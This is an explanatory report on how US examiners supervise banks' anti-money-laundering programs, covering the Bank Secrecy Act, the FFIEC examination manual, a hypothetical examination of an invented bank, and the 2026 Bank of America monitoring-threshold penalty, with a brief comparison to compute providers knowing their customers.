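# How bank examiners supervise anti-money-laundering programs, and what regulators of computing power could borrow

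## What banks must do against money laundering, and who checks them

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* divides it into three steps: criminals place dirty money in the financial system, move it between accounts until its origin is hard to follow, and then bring it back as apparently clean funds. Much of that movement runs through banks, so US law makes banks responsible for much of the work of detecting it. A bank must identify its customers, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Government examiners check whether it does so.

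Banks' anti-money-laundering duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law that Congress has amended many times. Despite its name, the Act requires banks to keep records for the government and send it reports. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that dates from 1990, writes and enforces the rules under the Act and receives the reports.

### How the duties grew

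The 1970 Act mostly required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people who made them and keep records. One purpose was to leave a trail from which an investigator could reconstruct activity in an account, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's examination manual. Money laundering became a federal crime only in 1986, when Congress also directed banks to set up procedures for complying with the 1970 Act.

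The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 changed the nature of the job. It introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a firm files with FinCEN when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. A cash report needs only a cash total, whereas a SAR needs someone at the bank to form a judgment. The same law let the Treasury set minimum standards for an anti-money-laundering program, or AML program. FinCEN (2026), in the background to a proposed rule, traces the four required parts to that law:

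- internal policies, procedures and controls;
- a compliance officer;
- continuing training for employees;
- independent testing of the program, which the bank's own staff or an outside party may carry out.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made AML programs mandatory across the financial industry and added requirements for identifying customers. In 2016 FinCEN issued a rule that added a fifth part, customer due diligence, which means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what activity to expect from it. Compliance staff often call this the "fifth pillar".

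The most recent overhaul, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a defense bill. Under the Act, programs should direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones, and the Treasury must publish national priorities that supervisors will use when examining firms. The Treasury published the first priorities in June 2021, but updating the program rules to reflect the new approach has taken much longer. In August 2026, *Subpart B—Programs* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed the older five parts for banks.

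### One payment, from account opening to a police search

A hypothetical customer in *AML Compliance Failures* (2026), an article in the legal directory The Legal 500, illustrates the duties. A US equipment distributor opens a bank account. It later starts receiving payments from unrelated overseas entities and quickly passes the money on to recipients with no connection to its stated business.

Before the first deposit, the bank must obtain the company's name, a physical address and an identification number, normally a taxpayer number. It then verifies the company's identity, for instance from certified articles of incorporation or a business license, until it can form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It also compares the customer with government lists of suspected terrorists. The bank must have written procedures that cover when to refuse or close the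 account, and when to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), if verification fails. It keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

None of this would stop the distributor, whose papers are genuine. In customer due diligence, the bank also identifies anyone who holds at least 25% of the company's equity, and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. It asks what the account is for and builds a risk profile from the answer. An equipment distributor might expect to receive payments from domestic buyers and send money to a few manufacturers. The bank uses that expectation to interpret later payments, since a payment from abroad is unremarkable for an exporter but odd for a business that sells only to local contractors.

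When the overseas payments arrive, software at a large bank screens them against rules, such as one that looks for money leaving an account soon after it came in. More adaptive systems compare a customer's activity with its own past or with that of similar businesses. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners share, cautions against relying on an account's history alone. A check-cashing business normally withdraws cash to pay its customers, so one that has always deposited large sums of cash would look unusual only when compared with similar businesses.

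If a rule matches, the system produces an alert, which a person has to review. The investigator pulls the customer file and asks whether the distributor has changed its business, whether its explanation is credible and whether the facts meet the standard for reporting. Many alerts have innocent explanations, but the bank must still have enough people to review them. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* says a bank should not set the volume of alerts and investigations solely to fit its existing staff, and examiners check for this.

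If the distributor has no good answer, the bank may have to file a SAR. It must do so when the transactions total $5,000 or more and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve illegal activity, were designed to evade the BSA, or have no apparent lawful purpose and do not fit the customer. The bank does not need to prove a crime. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it cannot yet name a suspect. Federal law protects the bank and its staff from civil liability for reporting. Filing does not by itself freeze the money or close the account, so the bank must decide whether to keep the customer. If the activity continues, the bank keeps monitoring and reporting it.

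The report goes into a FinCEN database with millions of others. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs for that year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, and 21.5 million cash reports. Police officers and other authorized users at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database through FinCEN's tool, and some federal agencies search it through their own systems. Together they ran more than 63.9 million searches in the year. An agent already investigating one of the overseas entities might search for its name and find the distributor. Or a SAR review team might pick out the report and assign it as a new lead. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators lead or join such teams in 94 federal judicial districts.

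The best figures on how often the reports matter come from those same investigators. IRS (2026) reports that they searched the filings in 94% of cases in fiscal 2025, which shows little more than that they routinely check. Almost 89% of investigations had at least one BSA filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a filing. Most of those began with a SAR, so a SAR started roughly one investigation in ten. These numbers suggest that filings more often add information to cases that are already open. The Federal Bureau of Investigation's figures vary widely by type of crime. SARs or cash reports were linked to 47.6% of active investigations in its organized-crime drug program and 15.1% in international terrorism. Neither agency's figures show what share of the 4.8 million SARs any investigator used, and the IRS investigators work on financial crime, where one would expect bank records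 to help most.

### How examining differs from investigating

An examination is a recurring government review of a firm's records, systems and staff. Examiners don't need to suspect a violation to start one, whereas a criminal investigation starts from a suspected offense and tries to establish who committed it.

A criminal investigator looking at the distributor's account would want to know where the money came from and whether the owners broke the law. An examiner would want to know why the bank's system did or did not produce an alert, who reviewed any alert and how that person reached a decision. Examiners do not ignore crimes they come across, but finding crimes is not the purpose of their visit. FDIC's *Suspicious Activity and Criminal Violations* (2004) describes their task as evaluating a bank's internal controls and management systems while staying alert for irregular activity.

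The FFIEC bars examiners from reviewing or sampling specific national security letters, which are secret written demands the FBI uses to get financial records from banks in counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases. Banks must still have procedures for handling the letters.

The regulations also separate the two powers. The Treasury's enforcement rule, as reproduced in eCFR, gives the authority to examine firms to a list of regulators, most of which already supervise those firms for other reasons. It gives the authority to investigate criminal violations of the BSA rules to the IRS and, for reports on cash that people carry or ship across the border, to Customs and Border Protection. The IRS therefore has both powers, which it divides between civil examiners and criminal investigators.

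| Who examines | Which firms |
|---|---|
| The federal bank agencies: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration | The banks and credit unions that each already examines for financial soundness |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) under its oversight | Broker-dealers; the SEC also examines mutual funds |
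| The IRS | Most financial firms without a federal bank supervisor, such as casinos and money transmitters |
| State regulators | Banks that the state charters and money transmitters that it licenses, under state law |

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes rules for its member firms and examines them under a government agency's oversight. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees futures firms, which are not in the table.

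FinCEN has overall authority for enforcement and compliance, coordinates the federal agencies that examine on its behalf, and receives periodic reports from them. Its director can also examine a firm's records directly and impose civil penalties under the BSA rules. IRS guidance to its staff describes the IRS delegation as limited to "examining" for compliance, so the IRS inspects casinos but does not set the BSA penalties. The bank agencies have more independence because they can issue orders under their own banking statutes. FinCEN imposes few penalties, but they can be very large. For fiscal 2025 it lists three, totaling over $1.3 billion, against a bank, a money services business and a card club.

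This arrangement lets FinCEN oversee many firms without a large examination staff of its own, because it relies on other agencies' examiners, who already know the businesses. It also makes FinCEN dependent on how those agencies choose to examine.

### Two ways to judge a program

In a program-adequacy review, examiners check whether the required parts of a program exist and are reasonably designed. Outcome testing measures what the program catches and misses, for example by investigating a sample of activity it did not flag.

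Cash deposits illustrate both program-adequacy review and outcome testing. Because banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, some customers break up their deposits to stay below that amount, a practice known as structuring. In a program-adequacy review, an examiner might confirm that the bank has a written procedure for detecting structuring, software with a rule for it, trained staff to review the alerts, and a record of management approving the threshold. A bank could have all of these and still miss structuring if its software flags only daily cash totals above $10,000. A careful reviewer might notice this flaw, but outcome testing would expose it more directly. A tester would sample accounts with repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 and no alerts, investigate them as if there had been alerts, and count how many warranted a suspicious activity report (SAR).

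A check on whether the controls operate at all falls between the two. The Legal 500 suggests following selected transactions through the process to see whether the data entered the system, the intended rule ran, someone reviewed the alert and the findings reached the person who decides. This catches a broken data feed or an abandoned queue of alerts, but it would not reveal a rule that works as designed and targets the wrong activity.

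The bank examiners' manual focuses mainly on whether a bank's program is adequate, but it also includes some testing. Under the manual, examiners should concentrate on policies, procedures and processes, because no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. They should also review individual decisions on whether to file a SAR. This review can reveal poor judgment in the cases that reached a decision-maker, but it does not measure the activity that nobody flagged.

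The emphasis on adequacy has practical reasons. A bank can know in advance what an examiner will ask for, and two examiners can apply the same list to different banks. Outcome testing takes investigators' time, and its result depends on their judgment because a suspicious payment rarely comes with proof that it was criminal. But only outcome testing shows directly whether the program finds what the law requires it to find.

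### The same problem with AI chips

Governments now expect companies that rent out computing power to know who uses their chips, which is a version of the bank's first duty. The United States, for example, set this expectation in a 2026 rule on chip access. Developers train and run advanced AI systems on large numbers of specialized chips, and a customer that cannot buy these chips may be able to rent time on them from a cloud provider or data center. Someone has to check that providers know their users, and decide whether to examine the providers' written procedures or the customers those procedures let through.

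## The federal examination manual and how an examination runs

Federal examiners review a bank's AML program using the Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Examination Manual, which is public. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the federal bank agencies and state supervisors agree on common standards, publishes it. Training material that the Indiana Bankers Association offered compliance staff in 2018 said the manual was 442 pages long and that they had to know it.

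### Why the agencies wrote a common manual

Before 2005 each agency had its own procedures for checking BSA compliance, and some examiners left little record of having followed them. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Examination Assessment of Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (2001) reported that the office could not always tell how much of a bank's compliance FDIC examiners had reviewed.

Banks' failures to comply later led members of Congress to doubt whether the agencies could oversee them. That concern prompted *Bank Secrecy Act* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that the agencies had similar procedures before 2005 but that examiners could apply them very differently. The agencies wrote the common manual, with FinCEN's participation, to make examinations more consistent. They issued it in June 2005 and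 trained examiners around the country to use it.

The agencies revised the whole manual in July 2006, but since 2018 they have rewritten it in pieces. FFIEC (2026) logs these changes, starting with new text on customer due diligence in May 2018. In April 2020 the agencies replaced the chapters on planning an examination, assessing the program and reaching conclusions. RegReport's *Agencies emphasize risk-focused approach in BSA/AML exam manual updates* (2020) describes the purpose as "risk-focusing", or spending more examination time where the risk of laundering is greater. New text on customer identification, cash reports and several types of customer followed in 2021. In August 2023 the agencies reorganized the sections on foreign banks without changing the underlying requirements.

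The latest revision, in February 2026, removed every reference to reputation risk, the risk that bad publicity will harm a bank. Orrick's *Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council removes reputation risk from BSA/AML manual* (2026) explains that the agencies were complying with an August 2025 executive order that required regulators to stop considering reputation risk. Banks' legal duties did not change.

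That deletion is the only logged change to the chapter on suspicious activity reporting. A notice at the top of the chapter refers examiners to two sets of questions and answers, from 2021 and 2025, for more current guidance on some topics. Examiners therefore have to read the chapter alongside later guidance that partly contradicts it. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) lists changes to the manual among the reforms left out of FinCEN's 2026 proposal to revise the program rules, so the proposal would not resolve this problem.

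### Planning the visit

Larkfield, an invented bank, has a state charter and $12 billion in assets, and the FDIC is its federal supervisor. Most of its customers are farms and shops. Since its last examination it has opened accounts for a dozen money transmitters, companies that send customers' money elsewhere, often abroad. It has also replaced the software that monitors transactions.

Federal law requires the FDIC to review Larkfield's AML program in every supervisory cycle. Examiners do much of their work before they arrive. They read the last examination report, management's responses to it, and the bank's correspondence with police and regulators, which might include subpoenas, penalties, or requests to keep a suspect's account open. FFIEC's *Risk-Focused BSA/AML Supervision Examination Procedures* also includes letters in which law enforcement thanks a bank for useful information. These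 letters are among the few records in the file that show a program's results.

Examiners then pull the bank's SARs and cash reports from FinCEN's database. They use these reports to find the customers who handle the most cash and the names that recur in SARs, and to choose accounts to test. Suppose Larkfield filed 900 SARs in the year before it changed its software and 400 in the year after. The agencies have no quotas for SARs, and FFIEC's *Risk-Focused BSA/AML Supervision* bars examiners from criticizing a bank solely because it files fewer than its peers. Examiners should still look for the reasons behind a significant change. Larkfield's new software may be better at ignoring innocent payments, or it may be missing suspicious ones.

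The rest of the plan is based on the bank's own risk assessment, which sets out where its products, customers and locations expose it to laundering. Larkfield wrote its assessment before it took on the money transmitters and never updated it. When an assessment is missing or inadequate, the examiners must write one themselves, so Larkfield cannot narrow the examination by omitting its riskiest customers.

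Examiners also read the results of independent testing, the audit that every AML program must include. Larkfield hired an outside firm, which checked large samples of cash reports and customer identification files and found few errors, but did not test the new monitoring software. If an audit is adequate and examiners can see its scope and working papers, they can rely on it and do less testing of their own. At Larkfield they accept the results on cash reports after a short check and save their time for examining the bank's monitoring.

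This reliance lets a small team cover a large bank, but it gives an auditor chosen by the bank some influence over where examiners look. Examiners' main protection is access to the auditor's working papers. An examiner who read only the summary of Larkfield's audit would have seen a nearly clean result and might have moved on.

The team now writes an examination plan, decides whether it needs a technology specialist and sends the bank a request letter, which should ask only for documents relevant to the plan. At a larger or more complex bank, examiners may instead spread several targeted reviews over the cycle, according to FFIEC's *Developing the BSA/AML Examination Plan*. One review might cover private banking and another the monitoring system. The examiners then combine the findings to judge the whole program.

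### Choosing what to test

Under the manual, examiners must do some testing in each cycle, though they need not test every area. They can inspect individual transactions and files or do an analytical review, which usually means studying reports without examining the underlying transactions. Sample size depends on the bank's risk and the scope of the examination.

At Larkfield the team starts with three tests, all taken from the examples that FFIEC gives:

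- It compares the cash reports the bank filed with the bank's own list of large cash transactions.
- It pulls a sample of new accounts and checks that staff collected and verified the customers' identities.
- It samples 40 alerts from the new software, talks to the staff who reviewed them and follows each decision on whether to file a SAR.

The cash comparison is a simple form of outcome testing. Because the reporting threshold is fixed at $10,000, examiners can count the reports the bank should have filed but did not. Sampling alerts does not produce such a count for suspicious activity, and none of the eight examples in FFIEC's planning chapter involves investigating a sample of payments that the software did not flag.

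The list is only illustrative, and examiners also look at the monitoring system itself. FFIEC expects management to explain the thresholds it uses, test them periodically and have someone independent validate that the system detects what it should. Larkfield cannot produce a validation of its new software, so the technology specialist compares the wire transfers in the bank's payment records with those that reached the software, and finds that the transmitters' transfers never arrived. A programming error had excluded them for 14 months. The error explains why the riskiest new customers had produced almost no alerts, but it accounts for only part of the fall in SARs.

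### Judging the program and its SAR decisions

The examiners next assess each required part of the program, and treat customer due diligence as one of the internal controls. The bank has to carry out its program as well as write it. Larkfield's training records match its policy. Its compliance officer knows the law and reports to the board, but the board has twice refused her request for more analysts, and alerts now wait for weeks. Examiners have to consider her authority and staffing as well as her competence.

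FFIEC gives examiners much less room to dispute individual SAR decisions. It calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has an effective process for making it. If a bank followed its process and decided not to file, examiners should not criticize the decision unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. When the bank does file, examiners should generally accept its interpretation of the facts, although they check that the account is complete.

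Suppose the examiners would have filed SARs on three of the 40 alerts that Larkfield closed. In two cases the analyst had studied the customer file, followed the procedure and recorded a plausible reason, so the examiners don't criticize the decisions. In the third, the analyst had closed the alert without opening the file. The examiners look at more of his work and find 30 other alerts he closed the same way. They include this in their report because he ignored the bank's process, and they would include it even if none of the 30 customers turned out to be a criminal.

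This restraint is sensible because a bank that expected examiners to dispute every close call would be inclined to report almost everything. But the approach depends on examiners being able to reconstruct what the analyst did, and the guidance on records has changed. The manual's chapter still advises banks to document the specific reason for not filing, but the agencies' October 2025 questions and answers, quoted in Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance*, state that the BSA creates no requirement or expectation to document such a decision. A bank that stops keeping notes saves time on innocent alerts but leaves examiners with less evidence about the process they are supposed to judge.

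### Sorting minor faults from serious ones

At the end of the examination, the team decides whether the program as a whole is adequate. FFIEC's *Developing Conclusions and Finalizing the Exam* distinguishes isolated or technical violations, which are limited lapses in an otherwise adequate system, from systemic or repeat violations. Minor faults alone do not make a program inadequate, and examiners should not present them as if they did.

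A few late cash reports are normally a technical violation, but frequent late reports may be a systemic one. Examiners consider how many violations there are relative to the bank's activity, whether they share a cause, and whether they weaken the detection of suspicious activity. They also consider software errors. A small number of violations can count as systemic if they are severe, and many isolated ones across departments can point to a common weakness.

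| Finding at Larkfield | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 late cash reports out of 20,000 | Isolated violation | The delays were rare and had no common cause |
| Two alerts on which examiners would have filed SARs | No criticism | The analyst followed the process and gave a reason |
| 31 alerts closed without opening the customer file | Deficiency to correct, and possibly systemic | One analyst repeatedly ignored procedure, and nobody checked his work |
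| 14 months of transfers missing from the software | Systemic violation | A single error disabled monitoring of higher-risk customers |

The examiners discuss their preliminary conclusions with management before they write the report of examination, which must state whether the overall program is adequate and explain the cause of any substantive deficiency. They report systemic violations to the board of directors. If they think a formal or informal enforcement action may be necessary, they consult their agency's supervisors and legal staff, as the FFIEC prescribes.

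According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the FDIC has stated that the vast majority of its banks correct BSA deficiencies in the normal course of supervision, without a formal enforcement action. A rule that the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) finalized in August 2026 may further narrow what examiners criticize, because it directs them to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

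### When the law requires an order

For some failures, the agency has no choice about enforcement once it has made its findings. Section 1818(s) of Title 12 of the US Code directs each federal bank agency to require AML programs, to review them in its examinations and to describe any problem in its reports. A parallel provision covers credit unions. The agency "shall" issue a cease and desist order, a formal order to stop violations and repair their causes, in two situations:

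- The bank has failed to establish and maintain the required program.
- The bank has failed to correct a problem with the program that the agency previously reported to it.

A bank that accepts such an order without contesting it agrees to a consent order.

The statute leaves open what counts as a failure or a problem, so the agencies have issued joint guidance on their interpretation, first in July 2007. According to American Banker's *Agencies Give Unified BSA Guidance*, one of "two sure paths" to an order was failing to fix problems that examiners had identified. The article's example was a San Francisco bank that apparently had not done enough to fix the weaknesses listed in a March 2005 memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement with a regulator.

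The current version, FFIEC's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Requirements*, treats a program as failed if the bank lacks an adequate written program or does not carry out the one it has. Defects in one part can also be enough if they make the program ineffective, for example when weak testing coincides with highly suspicious activity. Poor training alone would ordinarily lead only to criticism, unless it was so bad that the whole program did not work.

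Larkfield is a close case. The agencies would issue an order if a control failure in a high-risk area significantly affected the overall program, even if every other part was satisfactory. The transmitters are high-risk customers, and the software missed all their transfers. But the transmitters make up a small share of the bank's business, and branch staff had referred some suspicious transfers by hand. Suppose the FDIC decides that the overall program still functions and reports the software error to the board as a matter it must correct. Another team could reasonably have decided the opposite, and the bank would then face a mandatory order.

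At the next examination the agency has less room for judgment. If the transmitters' transfers are still missing, Larkfield has failed to correct a reported problem, and the agency must issue an order. An order is not required if the repair is unfinished but the agency finds "acceptable substantial progress", an exception that allows for the time system changes take. If Larkfield has repaired the software but its training is now out of date, the agency can respond in other ways, because the new problem is not substantially the same as the old one.

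The mandatory rule therefore puts the most pressure on a bank that has ignored a warning. The wording of the first report also matters a great deal, because a substantive deficiency that the board must correct starts the process, while a suggestion for improvement or an isolated violation normally does not. An order can also affect a later merger, since the agencies must consider a bank's anti-money-laundering record when it applies to merge. Fines are a separate decision under other laws.

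### Shorter examinations for community banks

The OCC, which supervises national banks, has used lighter procedures for its community banks in examinations that began on or after February 1, 2026. It defines community banks as those with up to $30 billion in assets, so Larkfield would qualify if it had a national charter. OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2025), the bulletin announcing the change, attributes it to the undue burden that the common manual's minimum procedures can place on examiners and banks when a bank's business presents little risk.

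The examiner still plans the visit, assesses the program and writes conclusions, but has more discretion at each stage. The OCC's *Community Bank BSA/AML Examination Procedures* (2025) encourages examiners to rely on satisfactory independent testing. It also lets them reuse the previous examination's conclusions about the compliance officer and training if those findings were satisfactory and the bank's risk, staff and operations have not materially changed. Examiners cannot reuse conclusions if the current examination has adverse findings or the audit has material ones, and they cannot carry conclusions forward for two consecutive examinations.

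The more important discretion is over testing, which examiners can limit to analytical reviews without inspecting any individual transactions. This may be less of a break with the common manual than it appears, since the manual already counts an analytical review as testing. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) calls the change incremental and notes that examiners could already rely on good audits. It also finds it unclear how the two sets of instructions fit together. The OCC described its procedures as a supplement to the manual, but they are the baseline, and examiners add steps from the manual when a bank's risks call for them.

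Larkfield would gain little if its examiners applied the conditions carefully. It has new high-risk customers, new software and an audit that skipped the software, which are all reasons for a full review. Reduced testing should go to a bank with stable, local business. It is difficult to tell the two kinds of bank apart before the examination begins. On the day it announced the procedures, the OCC also ended an annual survey of community banks' products, customers and locations, which it had used since 2005 to plan examinations and find high-risk activity. The OCC thinks it can get the information in other ways, and its examiners also have a payment analytics tool. They will still need good information on risk to decide safely that a bank needs less testing.

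### How consistent are examiners?

The common manual only partly solved the problem that led to it. GAO found in 2006 that the agencies had changed their examination tools to match the manual and improved their tracking of violations, but still used different guidance and terms to classify compliance problems. Those differences matter because an agency's decision to classify something as a technical violation or a substantive problem can determine whether it must issue an order.

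GAO reviewed the subject again after the 2008 examinations and found that several regulators were checking compliance with the same law, sometimes within a single large company. These regulators had no forum of their own for promoting consistency and reducing unnecessary work. American Banker's *Anti-Laundering Teamwork Urged* also reported GAO's finding that regulators had conducted fewer anti-money-laundering examinations in 2008 than in each of the previous three years. Both reviews are old, and their findings on procedures and coordination do not show how often two teams would reach different conclusions about the same bank.

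More recent evidence comes from banks and their lawyers, who have an interest in lighter supervision. Community banks complain that examiners hold them to the standards of much larger firms, and that "best practices" gradually become requirements. In one well-documented case, FinCEN suggested that banks file a further report at least every 90 days while suspicious activity continued, which was originally meant to reduce repeated filings. The manual repeated the suggestion, and over time examiners came to expect a separate review of the customer after every SAR, as Davis Polk recounts. The manual had made examiners more consistent in enforcing something the law did not require, and in October 2025 the agencies had to clarify that banks did not have to conduct these reviews.

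### What a public manual gives a bank, and what it gives away

A bank can read the examiners' instructions for free before the examiners arrive, and can download many of the procedures as documents to fill in. A bank that wants to comply can use them to find its own weaknesses, and Bankers Compliance's *Auditing BSA/AML/CFT* recommends the manual as a basis for internal audits. Larkfield's auditor could have found the software error a year earlier by working through the chapter on monitoring.

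The manual also gives a bank grounds to challenge an examiner. At the OCC, a bank can appeal to an ombudsman, an official who reviews disputed findings. According to an OCC summary, one bank argued that criticism of its investigations rested on isolated incidents and that decisions to file SARs were inherently subjective. In a 2019 appeal, another bank argued that citing it for a violation was inconsistent with the manual. It also disputed a demand for a lookback, a review of past transactions to find activity it should have reported. The manual was one of the main standards the ombudsman applied in a 2017 appeal (OCC, 2017). Banks would have much less to cite in an appeal if examiners' instructions were secret.

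Publishing the manual also has drawbacks. Its chapter on suspicious activity describes common filters, such as one that adds up cash transactions of around $3,000 over 15 days. A launderer could learn which patterns to avoid, although banks choose their own thresholds and do not publish them. A bigger drawback is that banks know what examiners usually check and can focus their effort there.

The agencies do withhold some details of an examination. A bank knows that examiners may sample its alerts, but it does not choose the sample, and examiners can pick accounts from FinCEN's data before they speak to anyone at the bank. This works well for cash reports because any large transaction could be reviewed, so the bank's safest course is to report them all correctly. It works less well for suspicious activity because the bank's own software settings determine which alerts examiners can sample.

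## Bank of America's transaction monitoring and the testing that exposed it

For years, one setting in Bank of America's monitoring software kept investigators from reviewing many suspicious customers, and the bank's own tests repeatedly pointed to the problem. On October 13, 2026, FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion, and the bank admitted that it had willfully violated the BSA. KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026) ranks the penalty as the third largest in the Treasury's history, behind those against the crypto exchange Binance and TD Bank.

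### How an alert became a case

The bank built its own monitoring system, Event Processor. It generally did not send individual alerts to investigators. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law firm's account of the FinCEN order, describes a process that used points:

1. The system gave each alert a score.
2. It combined alerts about the same customer into a group and added up their scores.
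3. It opened a case for an investigator only if the group reached 20 points within 13 months.

Grouping a customer's alerts can help an investigator spot a pattern that no single alert reveals. But whether a case opens depends on both the points each alert earns and the threshold. Suppose a shop owner makes one suspicious cash deposit a month and each deposit earns one point. The total climbs to 13 and stays there, because an old point then drops out whenever a new one is added. The owner could continue for a decade without triggering a case. If each deposit earned two points, a case would open in the tenth month.

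Bank of America's tests repeatedly showed that certain high-risk factors earned only one point or none. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, report that the bank scored structuring and some cash-machine activity at zero for certain customers it classed as exempt. FinCEN found that the bank first set the 20-point line by "stakeholder judgment", meaning that people at the bank chose a number, and kept it until December 2023.

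### What the tests found just below the line

The bank tested its 20-point threshold by investigating groups that scored slightly below it and recording the SAR yield, the share that led to a report. If the threshold had been right, few of these groups would have warranted a SAR. Yields ranged from 38% to 45%, so the bank was failing to file about one report for every two or three such groups.

The bank was already doing this kind of outcome testing, and its validation reports repeatedly flagged both the yields and the badly set points. Yet when the bank adjusted the points in 2021, it lowered them overall. Legal 500 quotes the bank's aim of "case load reduction" and its reference to a "permissible" loss of SARs.

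A bank can defend missing some suspicious activity, but it needs to decide in advance how much. For most of the period, Bank of America had no objective limit on false negatives, the suspicious groups that its system failed to send for investigation, so nobody could show that a yield of 40% broke the bank's own rules.

In 2023 the bank's global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the controls. The second test found that Event Processor was "working as intended". Legal 500 presents the second test as a rerun of an unfavorable result, and advises other banks never to repeat a test simply because they dislike the results. Repeating a test can be legitimate if the first was flawed.

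### Why the line stayed at 20

Bank of America expected that lowering the alert threshold would double its investigations, adding about 16,000 a month, and require 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). That is about 21 investigations a month for each added employee, or one each working day.

FinCEN found that management had focused on resources instead of fixing the problem, and that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars. As a rough check, 750 extra employees at an assumed $100,000 a year each would have cost $75 million a year, or $450 million from 2018 through 2023. The fine was more than twice that, but it came years after the savings, and the bank could not have known it would be fined.

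### What the lower line brought in

After the bank lowered the threshold, a one-time lookback turned up nearly 8,900 suspicious activity reports (SARs) that it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion of activity, or about $450,000 per report on average.

*US fines Bank of America US$1.2b for anti-money laundering violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that the bank told the news agency AFP it files hundreds of thousands of SARs a year. Even at 200,000 a year, the 8,900 missing reports would equal less than 5% of one year's filings. That is compatible with a 40% yield, because the yield covers only the groups just below the old line, and there may have been few of those compared with the groups above it. The 8,900 is also a minimum, because a lookback based on a new line finds nothing below that line.

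Two accounts by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describe a broader OCC estimate differently. According to Crowley and Priamursky, the system captured suspicious activity between 2019 and 2023 but never escalated 18% to 44% of it to investigators. The firm's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) instead gives 18% to 44% as the share of potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed no SAR.

The two readings give very different totals. Suppose the system captured 1,000 pieces of activity and 440 never reached an investigator. If 40% of those 440 warranted a SAR, the bank missed 176 reports. On Lowenstein Sandler's reading, it missed 440. The first reading is more cautious, because activity that nobody investigated might have had an innocent explanation.

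Changing the threshold also did not guarantee that anyone would investigate the new alerts. In 2024, after the change, 200,000 alerts from the system had no assigned investigator. Some suspicious activity that scoring would once have screened out may instead have sat unexamined in the queue.

### What the points never covered

Event Processor gave only limited coverage to deposits of negotiable instruments, such as checks and money orders. High-risk customers deposited tens of billions of dollars this way with almost no monitoring, and the bank did not distinguish money orders from other instruments.

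Two online car-auction businesses show why this mattered. Between October 2020 and May 2025 they received more than 680,000 money orders, which formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million. The groups averaged about $3,000, and many totaled just under $3,000, the level at which identification rules apply. About a third had a connection to the southwest border. FinCEN recognized a known laundering method in which criminals buy vehicles with illicit money and export them.

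Better scoring alone would not have solved the problem, because the bank already knew about these customers. In 2022 its compliance staff recommended closing one customer's accounts after more than 100 anti-money-laundering cases. The employees who managed the relationship objected, describing the business as "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. Even after the bank lowered its score threshold, many transactions by other customers that were typical of Chinese money-laundering networks went through.

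For several years, the bank opened more than a third of its investigations only after a subpoena, a police inquiry or some other external event drew attention to a customer. Some cases will start this way at any bank, and there is no agreed normal share. But reports that begin with a subpoena concern people the police already suspect, so they are less likely to give investigators a new lead. The bank's risk ratings had the same weakness, because they depended more on subpoenas than on the bank's own assessment of its customers.

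### The 2024 order and the 2026 penalties

The OCC, which supervises Bank of America, acted first. OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), announced on December 23, cites both situations in which the law requires an order. The bank had failed to maintain an adequate program and had failed to make acceptable progress on a customer due diligence problem that the OCC had already reported to it. The OCC also found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for opening investigations, and too few resources to carry them out. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

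The order required the bank to document how it sets its thresholds, test them regularly and have them independently validated. After each validation, the board must receive a written account of any fault that kept suspicious activity from review, what the bank did about it, and the tests that confirm the fix. The bank must also record the key facts behind each decision not to file a SAR. Ten months later, the agencies told banks in general that the BSA does not require such records.

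The OCC found that, despite the repairs, the bank was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity more than a year after the order. In October 2026 the OCC imposed a $750 million penalty, the largest in the agency's history. FinCEN credited that sum against its own $1.2 billion penalty, leaving $450 million due under the FinCEN order, according to MundoNow's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). A separate $11.6 million settlement covered 475 apparent sanctions violations.

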